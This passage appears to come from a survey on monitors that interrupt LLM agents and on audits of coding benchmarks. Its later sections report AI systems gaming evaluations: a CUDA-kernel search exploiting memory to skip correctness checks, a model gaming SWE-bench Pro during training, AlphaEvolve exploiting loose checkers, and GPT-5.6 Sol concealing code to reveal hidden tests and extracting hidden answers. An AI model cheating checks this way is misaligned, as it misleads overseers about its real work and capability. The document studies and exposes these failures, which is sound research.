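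*ReDAct* (Piatrashyn, Kotelevskii and colleagues, 2026) tested deferral, in which a small, cheap model proposes each action and a larger model takes over when the small model's uncertainty is too high. The larger model reasons about the situation from scratch and chooses an action, which is used without being checked.

The small model does not state its confidence. The system calculates it from the probabilities that the model assigned to the tokens of its proposed command. The most successful measure was

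uncertainty = −(1/L) Σ log pᵢ,

where L is the number of tokens and pᵢ is the probability of each. A command of four tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.4 and 0.9 has an uncertainty of 0.31. If all four had a probability of 0.9, it would be 0.11. This costs almost nothing to compute, but it requires a model whose provider reveals these probabilities.

To test how well such measures identify bad steps, the researchers had GPT-5.2 label 2,411 steps from the household simulation ALFWorld. It judged 856 unhelpful, mostly because the agent was going in circles or searching the same place again. Unhelpful steps scored as more uncertain than helpful ones about 70 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. The probabilities of the tokens in the agent's written reasoning identified unhelpful steps less well than those of the tokens in its command.

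Even this modest signal was enough for good results. The researchers set the bar so that the small model would hand over about five steps per task. They used 400 household tasks and 200 mazes in which the agent had to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. As a control, they also handed over steps at random. With Qwen3-80B as the small model, the percentages of completed tasks were:

| Tasks and larger model | Small model alone | Random steps handed over | Uncertain steps handed over | Larger model alone |
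|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household, GPT-5.2 | 68.3 | 77.0 | 80.8 | 78.3 |
| Household, Qwen3-480B | 68.3 | 76.0 | 79.0 | 79.3 |
| Maze, GPT-5.2 | 85.5 | 93.0 | 95.0 | 99.0 |
| Maze, Qwen3-235B | 85.5 | 90.0 | 94.0 | 92.5 |

On the household tasks, handing uncertain steps to the larger model did about as well as using that model throughout, with roughly 15 percent as many calls to it. With Qwen3-480B, this approach cost $15.39 for the 400 tasks, compared with $9.22 for the small model alone and $52.44 for the large one alone.

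In the control, random handovers achieved between half and four fifths of the improvement, because a better model made some of the decisions. The uncertainty trigger beat random handovers by 2 to 4 points. For household tasks with GPT-5.2, the advantage was 3.8 points, but its size is uncertain because the two results had standard deviations of 1.1 and 2.6 points. The trials of DeAction and *BrowseConf* had no such control.

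Piatrashyn and colleagues motivate their method with mistakes that cannot be undone, such as stepping onto lava in a maze. However, the timing of the handovers suggests that the trigger is better suited to runs that go wrong gradually. On the household tasks, most handovers came late in a run, when the small model was already in a bad position and its uncertainty was rising. A stronger model can still rescue such a run, but it cannot restore something the agent destroyed earlier.

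The trigger also depends on the small model being uncertain when it is likely to be wrong. Llama 4 Maverick, which was poor at the mazes, handed over steps almost evenly throughout the run, and the researchers suggest that it was too weak at the task for its confidence to track whether it was right. A capable agent can also be confidently wrong. If it mistakes the user's video for a leftover file, it will probably write the delete command with high confidence, and a trigger based on its uncertainty would let the command run.

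## Experiments that re-run agents to measure what an interruption does

DeAction's live trial recorded whether a supervised agent finished its task, but not whether it would have finished without the interruptions. To find out, researchers can replay a recorded run up to a chosen step, intervene, let the agent finish and compare the result with the original. Suppose the shop's agent took twelve steps on the discount bug and its patch failed. The researchers restore the situation after step six, insert a hint and let the agent continue. If the new patch is correct, the hint rescued the run. If they do the same with a run that had succeeded and the agent abandons its good patch, the hint spoiled that run.

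*CausalFlow* (2026) uses this design to find the step that caused a failure. It replaces one step, re-executes all the later ones and checks whether the run then succeeds. Because it starts only from failed runs, it can count failures that become successes but not successes that become failures. A restored situation may also differ from the original. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026), a survey, points out that a text record cannot restore hidden state or undo an irreversible operation or a change in an outside service. Most of these experiments therefore use simulations that researchers can reset.

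An interruption can be needless even if the monitor has noticed a real error. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,259 recorded runs with 1,403 errors and found that the agents recovered from 725 of the errors without help, often within a few steps. In one run, the agent typed an airport code into the browser's address bar instead of the departure field. It noticed the mistake one step later and was back on the airline's site three steps after that. The study did not re-run the agents, so it cannot show whether help would have been quicker or would have got in the way.

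### The break-even failure rate

Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, compare an agent's results on the same tasks with and without interruptions. Let p be the share of tasks that the agent fails on its own. The recovery rate, r, is the share of these failures that become successes with interruptions. The disruption rate, d, is the share of the agent's successes that become failures. Interruptions therefore rescue a share pr of all tasks and spoil a share (1 − p)d, so

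change in success rate = pr − (1 − p)d.

This is positive only if p(r + d) is greater than d, which gives the condition

p > d / (r + d).

Suppose an agent fails 30 percent of its tasks, and an interruption turns 20 percent of failing runs into successes and 10 percent of successful runs into failures. Out of 1,000 runs, interrupting every one would fix 60 of the 300 failures and spoil 70 of the 700 successes, lowering the success rate by one percentage point. At these rates, interrupting every run raises the success rate only if the agent fails more than a third of its tasks.

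If a monitor flags 80 percent of failing runs and 20 percent of good ones, it interrupts 240 failing runs and rescues 48. It also interrupts 140 good runs and spoils 14, so the success rate rises by 3.4 points. This calculation assumes that flagged runs respond to help as other runs do. An equally accurate monitor could mostly flag hopeless runs. If only 5 percent of the flagged failures can be rescued, it rescues 12 runs and spoils 14, which slightly lowers the success rate.

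Vasudev and colleagues measure r and d with the monitor switched on, so their rates already reflect its choices. In the favorable version of the example, the monitor as a whole turns 16 percent of failures into successes and 2 percent of successes into failures, which lowers the break-even failure rate from 33 to 11 percent.

### An accurate monitor that made agents worse

Vasudev and colleagues used a language model with only 0.6 billion parameters as the monitor in their trial. They trained it on 7,636 steps from agents' attempts at two sets of questions, labeling each step by whether the run eventually succeeded. On new tasks, the area under its ROC curve (AUROC) was 0.94, where guessing would give 0.5. The test steps came from only 21 tasks, so this figure is less certain than it looks.

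When the monitor estimated the chance of failure at above 60 percent, the system intervened, up to three times per run. One version, a rollback, undid the agent's latest action, restored the environment and let the agent try again. The other left the action in place but warned the agent that it might lead to failure. The researchers tested each version with and without a statistical correction for the monitor's overconfidence.

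They used three agents and three sets of tasks. HotPotQA has questions that require combining several facts, GAIA has harder questions that call for tools and web searches, and ALFWorld is the household simulation. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed, averaged over repeated runs:

| Tasks | Agent | No monitor | Four versions with the monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA (100) | Qwen-3-8B | 57.0 | 49.7 to 54.7 |
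| | GLM-4.7 | 70.3 | 66.7 to 70.3 |
| | MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0 | 34.7 to 38.5 |
| GAIA (30) | Qwen-3-8B | 18.9 | 8.9 to 14.5 |
| | GLM-4.7 | 34.4 | 23.3 to 31.1 |
| | MiniMax-M2.1 | 46.7 | 12.2 to 16.7 |
| ALFWorld (202) | Qwen-3-8B | 5.8 | 6.9 to 8.6 |
| | GLM-4.7 | 14.7 | 13.4 to 15.8 |
| | MiniMax-M2.1 | 16.1 | 15.3 to 16.6 |

On the two question sets, no version improved any agent's average, and MiniMax-M2.1 lost at least 25 points. Nearly all the harm came from interruptions in the first two steps of runs in which the agent already had the right answer. Asked when a variety show began, Qwen-3-8B immediately gave the correct year, 1974, but after three interruptions and a long search it answered 2004. Other runs ended with no answer because each interruption led to a new search, which triggered another interruption. This continued until the agent had used up its steps. With MiniMax-M2.1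 on HotPotQA, the share of runs without an answer rose from 3 to 46 percent.

Even with better settings, interrupting the agent did more harm than good. With Qwen-3-8B on HotPotQA, the agent scored 57 percent without a monitor, 54 percent with the best threshold, and 53 percent when interrupted only after the fifth step. Interrupting at random, at the same rate as the monitor, gave 49 percent, so the monitor chose somewhat better moments than chance.

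Vasudev and colleagues also trained monitors with 14 billion parameters in four configurations, but did not let them interrupt agents. None predicted failure better than the small monitor, probably because the training data covered too few kinds of task. The researchers then calculated the most that a perfect predictor could gain with these corrections, by counting only the interruptions of runs that had failed without them. On HotPotQA, the gain was 7.7 points for Qwen-3-8B, 4.7 for GLM-4.7 and 4.0 for MiniMax-M2.1. The gains were this small because most of the failing runs failed again after the interruption.

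ALFWorld was the exception. In a pilot with 50 tasks, Qwen-3-8B failed 89 percent of the time, and interruptions rescued 12 percent of its failures and spoiled 56 percent of its successes. The failure rate was above the break-even rate of 82 percent, so Vasudev and colleagues predicted a gain. In the full trial, the best version did raise success, by 2.8 points, but this is weak evidence for the method. The pilot had only about five successes per repetition from which to estimate d, and the gain was smaller than the 4 points that the trial could reliably detect.

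If r and d come from the same runs as the result, the condition always matches that result, because it only restates whether rescues outnumber spoiled runs. It is useful when a pilot supplies the rates for predicting later runs, though those rates may not carry over to other tasks. Across HotPotQA and GAIA, Vasudev and colleagues list 66 recoveries and 31 disruptions for Qwen-3-8B, which would mean a net gain, but its success rate fell on both sets. Their claim that each agent's ratio of disruptions to recoveries explains the size of the harm depends on these totals, which are weaker evidence than the success rates in the table.

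### Intervening at every step

In *From Uncertainty to Action*, Li, Duan and colleagues (2026) tried each of four corrections separately at every step except the last in 1,864 runs, and let the agent finish each time. A trial of a monitor, by contrast, shows the effect of help only at the steps the monitor flags. The experiment produced about 82,000 continuations, an average of 44 per run. The two agents, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.6-35B, worked in ALFWorld, in a simulated store called WebShop, and in AppWorld, where an agent writes code to operate simulated apps and tests check the result.

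Each correction inserted a message before the agent's next step:

| Correction | What the agent received |
|---|---|
| Reflection | Its own assessment of its progress, with an instruction to keep making such assessments |
| Critic feedback | A critique from a model that had checked the work in a copy of the environment, and a corrected next step |
| Stronger model | A next action to carry out exactly as given |
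| Memory-based guidance | A diagnosis and suggested actions, based on mistakes the agent had made on other tasks |

All four did harm when they interrupted successful AppWorld runs at a random step. The most harmful one made about 14 percent of Gemma's successful runs fail, and 32 percent of Qwen's. Qwen completes 65.5 percent of the AppWorld tasks on its own, so if the system used a correction in every run and it disrupted 32 percent of the successes, it would have to rescue about 61 percent of the failures to break even.

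The agents' uncertainty somewhat predicted failure. A classifier that combined 14 measures of uncertainty over a finished AppWorld run distinguished failed runs from successful ones with an AUROC of 0.73 for Gemma and 0.71 for Qwen. Most of the measures come from the probabilities that the model assigns to its own words. Another is the probability that the model assigns to "true" when judging whether its step was correct.

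But uncertainty barely predicted where guidance would help. For each failed run, Li, Duan and colleagues ranked the steps by uncertainty and by how much memory-based guidance at that step improved the result. A rank correlation of 1 would mean the two rankings match, and 0 that they are unrelated. The best measure, the model's judgment of its own step, had a median correlation of only 0.15. This measure was also among the weakest at detecting which of Gemma's runs would fail, so a team that chooses the best failure detector may get a poor guide to when to intervene.

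The location of the mistake did not reliably show the best time to help either. A model that reviewed the finished runs usually placed the first error in the last third of a run that could be rescued, but help was most effective in the middle. The best time also depended on the kind of help. When the steps within a run were ranked by how much each of the four corrections helped, the rankings for different corrections had average correlations of only 0.02 to 0.19.

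A high predicted risk of failure can mean that an agent needs help or that help would be useless. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Control*, replayed ALFWorld runs and tried three actions from the same point: continuing, handing over to an expert and quitting. When the predicted risk was above 70 percent, handing over was best in 46 percent of cases and quitting in 48 percent. The two kinds of case had similar risk scores, so no threshold could separate them. *Same Signal, Opposite Meaning* (2026) tested six environments and three models and found that the same uncertainty signal could predict that extra computation would help in one setting and do harm in another.

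### Training a monitor on the effect of help

Li, Duan and colleagues used their measured outcomes to train a monitor called Value of Steering. It uses the 14 uncertainty measures and a step's position in the run to estimate how much the final score would change if the agent received memory-based guidance at that step. The monitor can be used during a run or after it has finished, in which case the agent resumes from the most promising step with guidance.

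The monitor intervenes in a run only when the benefit it estimates reaches a threshold, which the researchers set by limiting the share of successful training runs that it would interrupt. If there are 100 such runs and the limit is 10 percent, they take the monitor's highest estimate from each run and set the threshold so that only the top ten exceed it. They choose the limit, between 5 and 30 percent, that gives the best results on the training tasks. The limit applies to all interruptions of successful runs, whether or not they spoil the run, and it may not hold exactly on new tasks.

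Li, Duan and colleagues compared this monitor with five existing triggers based on uncertainty. ReDAct's trigger reacts to improbable words. AUQ's reacts to an agent's low confidence in its own step. DS-MCM's looks for unusual entropy in the agent's reasoning, where entropy measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next words. A classifier by Barbi, Yoran and Geva predicts success from entropy and the step number. The fifth, DIAL, comes from *Same Signal, Opposite Meaning* and learns from trials whether help paid off. It gained at most one point on AppWorld. The table gives the percentage of AppWorld tasks completed with the others:

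| Trigger | Gemma, after a finished run | Gemma, during the run | Qwen, after a finished run | Qwen, during the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 69.0 | 69.0 | 65.5 | 65.5 |
| AUQ | 68.1 | 69.2 | 65.1 | 65.1 |
| Barbi's classifier | 69.7 | 69.7 | 65.3 | 65.3 |
| DS-MCM | 70.4 | 71.2 | 64.8 | 64.7 |
| ReDAct | 69.3 | 69.4 | 66.0 | 64.3 |
| Value of Steering | 73.4 | 73.6 | 66.5 | 66.6 |

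The existing triggers improved Gemma's score little and mostly lowered Qwen's by a fraction of a point. These results do not measure how well the complete systems work, because the researchers reproduced only the rules for when to intervene and often paired them with a different correction. The new monitor raised Gemma's score by about 4.5 points and Qwen's by about one. Each test used half of AppWorld's 258 tasks, so these gains amount to about six tasks for Gemma and one for Qwen. The researchers had also tuned the monitor's settings on AppWorld, which may have inflated its results there.

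Part of the monitor's gain came from limiting its interruptions. Interrupting every AppWorld run once, at a step chosen using the training tasks, lowered Qwen's score by 9.9 points. Across all three benchmarks, raising the monitor's limit to 100 percent reduced its gain in nine of twelve settings. With the original limit, agents assisted by the monitor outperformed unassisted agents in all twelve settings, by 7.8 points on average. The largest gain was on ALFWorld, where Qwen's success rate rose from 52.5 to 78.4 percent when the monitor reviewed finished runs.

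Li, Duan and colleagues also trained the same monitor to predict failure instead of the benefit of help. When this version was used after runs had finished, Gemma's AppWorld result was 69.3 percent, down from 73.4 percent with the original training target and almost the same as without a monitor. When it was used during runs, the result dropped only from 73.6 to 72.5 percent.

Zhang and colleagues found a larger effect on ALFWorld. They measured regret, or how much worse the chosen action turned out than the best available one, after subtracting costs. With the same inputs and kind of model, training on the results of handing over instead of on failure reduced average regret from 0.51 to 0.09. These comparisons used an ideal expert. In a live test on 300 new tasks, with GPT-5.4 taking over, the system trained on handover results handed over 35 percent of runs and completed 45 percent of tasks,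 while a system triggered by predicted failure handed over 48 percent and completed 37 percent.

Such training needs many re-runs for each agent, task type and correction. A shop could re-run its coding agent in a copy of the repository, but it would need a simulated mail system and simulated customers to re-run email tasks.

### When failure becomes predictable

A monitor needs early evidence to interrupt an agent early. *Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested when such evidence appears in long research tasks, in which an agent may make up to 80 searches and page visits. Five open models made eight attempts at each of 646 questions from three benchmarks and stated their confidence at every step. The researchers also calculated four measures from the probabilities of the models' words.

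Halfway through a run, none of these signals predicted failure with an average AUROC above 0.60, and at 90 percent all were still below 0.70. At the end, stated confidence reached 0.85. Combining the signals did not improve early prediction.

Li, Yu and colleagues attribute this to changes of direction. An agent's doubts about a path it later abandons are weak evidence about its final answer. In one run, the agent was looking for a headmaster who had taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. Its confidence fell from 70 to 55 percent as it searched for headmasters who became ambassadors, then for a headmaster whose student won a Nobel Prize, and then for both clues together. The combined search led it to Francis L. Bartels, and it finished with 95 percent confidence. On BrowseComp, a set of hard web-search questions, 87 percent of runs included at least one change of direction,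 and the average run had 8.5.

The early signals may have looked worse because the confidence question at each step was about how likely the next search was to yield useful information, not how likely the final answer was to be right. However, when the question was about the final answer, the one model tested showed the same late rise. The evidence that changes of direction are the cause is weaker. Confidence did become more informative after the last change, but those steps are also closer to the end of the run, when confidence becomes more informative anyway.

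Early prediction worked better on TerminalBench, where agents work at a command line. The agent's confidence halfway through predicted the outcome with an AUROC of 0.66 to 0.78. Li, Yu and colleagues suggest that this is because commands leave lasting changes, so an early mistake is more likely to affect the result. In a small test on BrowseComp, a separate model that looked for repeated failed searches had an AUROC of 0.68 halfway through, compared with 0.56 for the agent's own confidence. The finding therefore applies mainly to an agent's own uncertainty in tasks where it can change course freely, and a monitor that reads the work may do better.

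### Interrupting a run or choosing among finished ones

If failure is easier to recognize at the end, a system can let the agent finish and then decide whether to keep the result. Vasudev and colleagues compared the best possible outcome of this approach with the best possible outcome of interruption. In one case, a perfect predictor interrupted only the runs that would fail. In the other, the agent made two complete runs and a perfect checker picked the better one. The table shows the percentage of HotPotQA questions answered correctly:

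| Agent | One run | Perfectly chosen interruptions | Perfect choice between two runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 57.0 | 64.7 | 68.0 |
| GLM-4.7 | 70.3 | 75.0 | 77.0 |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0 | 68.0 | 75.0 |

Every agent gained more from a second complete run than from a rollback. For Qwen-3-8B, the second run recovered 11 of the 43 points lost to failure (about a quarter), while interruptions recovered 7.7 (about 18 percent). The extra run takes more computation, but it cannot harm the first.

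The same figures show how much results vary by chance. Ordinary reruns should turn successes into failures about as often as they turn failures into successes, so roughly a fifth of Qwen-3-8B's successes should fail if the agent does the task again. In the one set of runs that Vasudev and colleagues describe in detail, 11 of its 58 successes became failures with the monitor, which is also about a fifth. Much of the measured disruption may therefore be ordinary variation, although chance cannot explain the collapse in MiniMax-M2.1's performance.

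In practice, neither prediction nor selection is perfect. When Vasudev and colleagues used their monitor to choose between two runs with different outcomes, it chose correctly for 7 of 11 questions with GLM-4.7 and 2 of 8 with Qwen-3-8B. These samples are too small to show whether the monitor selects well.

Li, Yu and colleagues compared two working systems. AUQ made the agent stop and reflect whenever its confidence fell below 80 percent. A version of BrowseConf let the agent finish, then restarted the task if its final confidence was below 90 percent and told the agent that its previous answer was probably wrong. Restarting gave more correct answers with both agents on all three benchmarks, using a similar number of steps. This supports letting the agent finish before intervening in research tasks, where an abandoned search does no damage.

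Other signals may improve the choice among finished runs. In *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026) trained simple classifiers on three coding models' internal states as the models chose each action. On command-line, database and Python tasks, these classifiers predicted success with an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.84, compared with 0.45 to 0.70 for the probabilities of the models' words. The classifiers used the whole run and triggered no retries, so the study tested only prediction.

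### Advice and fresh samples

The trials show that predicting failure and improving the result are different tasks, but they differ on how much interruption can achieve. Vasudev and colleagues put the limit at 4 to 8 points, whereas Value of Steering reported gains of up to 26. The corrections also differed greatly. A warning that an action may lead to failure offers no alternative, while memory-based guidance identifies the problem and proposes the next action. But more explanation does not always help. When Vasudev and colleagues replaced their standard warning with a short explanation tailored to the task, Qwen-3-8B's success rate on HotPotQA rose from 49.7 to 54.0 percent, but MiniMax-M2.1's fell from 36.7 to 24.7 percent.

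The trials also used different agents with different baseline success rates. On ALFWorld, the agents in the trial by Vasudev and colleagues succeeded in 6 to 16 percent of tasks and were limited to 15 actions per task. Those in the trial by Li, Duan and colleagues succeeded in 53 to 75 percent. Vasudev and colleagues advise against interrupting agents that usually succeed, but Value of Steering raised Gemma's ALFWorld success rate from 74.5 to 82.6 percent by intervening during runs. Interruption can therefore help even agents that usually succeed, if the monitor rarely disturbs good runs and gives useful advice.

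Most of these corrections insert advice, so their results do not directly apply to a monitor that has the agent resample without advice. Two smaller comparisons come closer to this case. Vasudev and colleagues rolled agents back without adding a message. Qwen-3-8B scored 53.7 percent on HotPotQA, compared with 57.0 without a monitor, and GLM-4.7 scored 68.0 percent, compared with 70.3. Both losses are smaller than the 5 points the trial could reliably detect.

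Li, Duan and colleagues rewound runs without adding a message and trained a monitor to find the steps where this helped. Using the monitor to review finished ALFWorld runs gained 4.6 points with Gemma and 9.4 with Qwen. These gains may understate what fresh samples can do, because the agents always chose their most likely next word, which left a rewound run little opportunity to differ from the original.

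Drawing a fresh sample also doesn't tell the agent that the monitor flagged its first answer, so an agent that correctly answered 1974 will probably answer 1974 again.

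## Reviews of accepted work and reports from running systems

Several groups have re-examined software patches that passed the hidden tests of SWE-bench to find out how many of them were wrong.

### Wrong patches that passed the tests

In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) examined 877 patches from three agents that had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified. The benchmark runs only the test files that the developers changed in their own fix. The researchers also ran all the other test files in each repository, ignoring failures that concerned only coding style. They found that 68 patches, or 7.8 percent, failed a test that the developers' fix passed. One of these patches changed how the web framework Django encodes session data in a way that was incompatible with Django's existing decoding function.

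The researchers then had a language model write tests on which a patch and the developers' fix would behave differently. It succeeded for 260 patches, or 29.6 percent. A difference in behavior is not always an error, so they inspected a sample of 77 by hand. They judged 22 certainly wrong and 4 correct. They could not decide on the other 51, mostly because the issue didn't specify the intended behavior.

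One of the wrong patches was for SymPy, a mathematics library that sometimes wrongly reported imaginary coordinates. The patch switched off the check in that situation, so SymPy also accepted coordinates that were imaginary. An undecided case was a patch for Matplotlib, which crashed when a user saved a figure in a certain format. The patch stopped the crash, but the figure lost its link to its drawing canvas when the user loaded it again. The issue didn't specify whether the link should be kept.

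From this sample, Wang and colleagues estimate that 11 percent of all passing patches were wrong, which inflated the agents' scores by about 6 percentage points. The estimate treats every undecided patch as correct, and the share would be about 31 percent if they were all wrong.

Another audit, *UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), looked for issues whose tests were inadequate by having GPT-4o write additional tests, at a cost of about $1.60 per issue. When a patch and the developers' fix gave different results on a new test, two of the researchers reviewed the case. The audit found inadequate tests for 26 of the 500 issues in SWE-benchVerified, and 92 of the 584 passing patches for those issues were wrong. One issue required a curve-fitting function to handle missing data. The original test only covered values missing from both variables together, so it didn't catch a patch that stopped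 with an error when only one variable had a gap.

*UTBoost* also found faults in the program that reads the test results. When the record of a Django test ran over two lines, the program could mistake a comment for the test's name. A corrected version exposed 79 wrong patches that the benchmark had counted as passing.

Both audits covered the same 265 passing patches by the agent OpenHands. Wang and colleagues found 19 wrong patches among them just by running the repository's other tests, while the corrected score in *UTBoost* implies only six. Each method misses errors that another would find, so these counts are best treated as minimums.

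Reading every patch by hand gave a higher rate for an older agent. *SWE-Bench+* (2024) reports that 12.5 percent of the passing patches by an agent based on GPT-4 were incorrect and another 9.8 percent were incomplete. This fits the finding by Stroebl and colleagues that weaker models' passing programs are more often wrong, although the difference in method could also explain the higher rate.

### Patches that maintainers would not merge

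Maintainers, the developers who decide which changes a project adopts, usually require more of a patch than passing tests. METR (2026), a research organization that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers to review 296 patches by five AI models. The patches addressed 95 issues from three projects in SWE-bench Verified, and 265 of the patches had passed the hidden tests. METR did not tell the maintainers which patches came from AI.

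Maintainers can be inconsistent too. To measure this, METR included 47 human-written patches that the projects had adopted, and the maintainers approved only 68 percent of them. METR therefore divided each model's approval rate by 68 percent, so a model with 34 percent approval would score 50 percent. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI patches that passed the tests.

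Some rejected patches failed to fix the problem or broke other code. Others worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions, so a rejection doesn't always mean that the tests accepted a faulty program. The adjustment is also uncertain because the human patches are public. A maintainer might have recognized some and approved them more readily, which would make the AI patches look worse by comparison.

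The agents also had only one attempt, whereas human developers normally revise a patch after review, so METR does not claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable patches. A team that resamples could use a maintainer's comments to guide revisions to patches that pass the tests, which the agent would otherwise have no reason to change.

The choice of standard affects METR's best-known measure, the time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long a person would need, at which a model succeeds half the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the newest model in the review, had a time horizon of about 50 minutes when judged by the hidden tests and about 8 minutes when judged by the maintainers' decisions. METR considers the size of this gap more reliable than either figure.

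The difference may be greater for larger tasks. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the maintainers' tests on 38 percent of issues, but METR's staff reviewed only 15 patches and found none ready to merge. The human solutions to those issues averaged over 500 changed lines, compared with about 17 in the later study.

### Correct patches that the tests reject

Auditors look for false rejections by examining the tests for failed tasks instead of examining accepted patches. OpenAI audited 138 of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified. It chose them because its o3 model had not solved them consistently in 64 runs each, so they are not a typical sample. At least six software engineers independently reviewed each issue. OpenAI concluded that at least 59.4 percent of the 138 issues had flawed tests that reject correct patches.

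In 35.5 percent of the audited issues, the tests required details that the description doesn't mention. For example, the tests for one issue in Pylint, a tool that checks Python code, import a function called `get_annotation`, so a patch that solves the problem but gives the function another name fails immediately. In another 18.8 percent, the tests covered features outside the description. One SymPy issue describes a missing solution to an equation, but its tests also check fixes for two other bugs.

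The flawed issues make up at least 16 percent of the whole benchmark, a figure that assumes the 362 issues outside the audit have no flaws. Epoch AI, a research organization, had estimated that 5 to 10 percent of the issues in SWE-bench Verified were flawed. METR's maintainers found that the tests had rejected a valid patch for only one of the 27 issues they checked. Their sample was small and, like OpenAI's, not random. The issues in it were not ones that models usually fail, so the low rate does not contradict OpenAI's result.

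Resampling cannot easily overcome this kind of false rejection, because nearly every correct patch for the issue fails the tests. A patch might still pass if the agent guesses the required name or recalls it from training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 issues that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, and the model's reasoning shows that it recalled the parameter from a later version of Django. Resampling against such tests would favor patches that match the developers' code over others that repair the bug equally well.

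When OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, it recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. A few months later it audited that benchmark too, as described in its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as possibly broken. A review of the flagged tasks by AI agents under human supervision classified 200 as broken, or 27.4 percent of all the public tasks. A second review, in which five engineers checked each flagged task, classified 249 as broken, or 34.1 percent. OpenAI estimates the true share at about 30 percent and has withdrawn its recommendation.

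This 30 percent includes both kinds of mistake. Overly strict tests and missing requirements, which were among the main problems, lead to false rejections. Tests that cover too little lead to false acceptances. Such low coverage was the main fault in 4.1 percent of all tasks according to the agent review, and in 9.4 percent according to the engineers. These shares don't measure how many wrong patches passed, since an agent can also write a correct patch for a task with weak tests.

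Models often pass broken tasks. The best pass rate on SWE-bench Pro had reached 80.3 percent, so if 27 to 34 percent of the tasks are broken, the top model must have passed broken tasks amounting to at least 8 to 14 percent of the benchmark. Some of the patches that passed may be good, but others may be copied. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models took solutions from the projects' commit histories.

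### Searches that exploited the evaluation code

The patches in these audits came from agents that could not see the hidden tests. A search that receives a score for every candidate and builds on the best ones is much more likely to exploit faults in a checker. If a candidate scores highly because of a fault in the evaluation code, the search will keep it and develop it further.

In February 2025, Sakana AI presented the AI CUDA Engineer, which uses language models to translate machine-learning programs into CUDA kernels, small programs for Nvidia's graphics chips. The system then repeatedly modifies the kernels to make them faster. Sakana claimed that the kernels ran 10 to 100 times as fast as the original programs, and described the collection of kernels in its report as a "verified" dataset.

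The evaluation code was meant to check each kernel's output and measure its running time. But Sakana admitted, in a statement quoted in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025), that the system had found a memory exploit that let it avoid the correctness check in a number of cases. A kernel that doesn't have to produce the right output can be very fast, so a search for speed will favor it.

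According to the newsletter Import AI (2025), a Twitter user noticed the exploit while examining some of the published kernels, and independent tests failed to confirm the claimed speed-ups. Sakana then made its evaluation code more robust. It later introduced robust-kbench, a benchmark that checks kernels under more varied conditions, in *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*.

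Poolside, a company that develops coding models, caught a similar problem itself. Over one weekend of training, its Laguna M.1 model's score on SWE-bench Pro jumped by 20 percent to about 64 percent, which would have put it first on the leaderboard. Poolside's *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* says staff became suspicious because no other benchmark showed the same jump. They soon found the exploit and fixed it. Training, like resampling, favors whatever the checker accepts.

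The same difficulty arises in mathematical searches when the checker only approximates the problem. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve uses language models to write and improve programs that construct mathematical objects, such as arrangements of points, and a checker gives each object a numerical score. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano, Tao and Wagner applied it to a wide range of problems. In some cases, the search exploited a loose checker instead of finding a better construction.

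In a simplified example, the task is to arrange points so that certain distances between them are exactly equal. Computers usually store decimals with limited precision, so the checker accepts two distances as equal if they differ by less than a billionth. The search can then place many of the points almost on top of each other. The checker accepts the distances between them as equal because they are all close to zero, although the arrangement does not solve the problem. A mathematician who plotted the points would notice the error at once. The researchers could fix the checker by using exact arithmetic, or by calculating the largest possible error and accepting an arrangement only if it would still qualify with that error.

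Unlike ordinary gaps in a test suite, these faults often produce results that a person can see are worthless by looking at them. But nobody looks at most candidates in a large search, and the ones that exploit the checker rank at the top as apparent successes.

### GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got very different results depending on how it scored cheating. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the evaluation environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model's intermediate submissions concealed code that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

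| How METR scored attempts with cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gives the lowest figure. However, a model that cheated on a task might have been able to solve it honestly. Leaving out these attempts avoids that problem but removes all the data for several of the longest and most informative tasks. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

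A checker that uses only the final score would count the cheating attempts as successes. The estimate depends heavily on a few long tasks, so a handful of attempts can change it greatly, and the difference between 11 and 270 hours does not mean that the checker would accept 24 times as many solutions. Even a modest number of false acceptances can make a measurement of a capable agent useless if they fall on the hardest tasks.

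GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest rate of detected cheating among the public models that METR had tested with the same agent software. METR believes that the instructions and task wording also affect this rate, which is consistent with the large effect of prompts in *ImpossibleBench*. OpenAI reviewed METR's account before publication under a confidentiality agreement, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

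### Anthropic's selection procedure

Anthropic has documented how it selects patches for the "high compute" coding scores of its Claude models. The model writes several patches for each issue. Anthropic discards every patch that breaks the visible regression tests, the tests already in the repository that check whether existing features still work. A scoring model then ranks the remaining patches, and Anthropic submits the highest-scoring one.

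The existing tests and the learned verifier catch different errors, as they did in R2E-Gym, which also combined the two. Filtering with the tests first removes patches that demonstrably break something, even if the verifier would score them highly.

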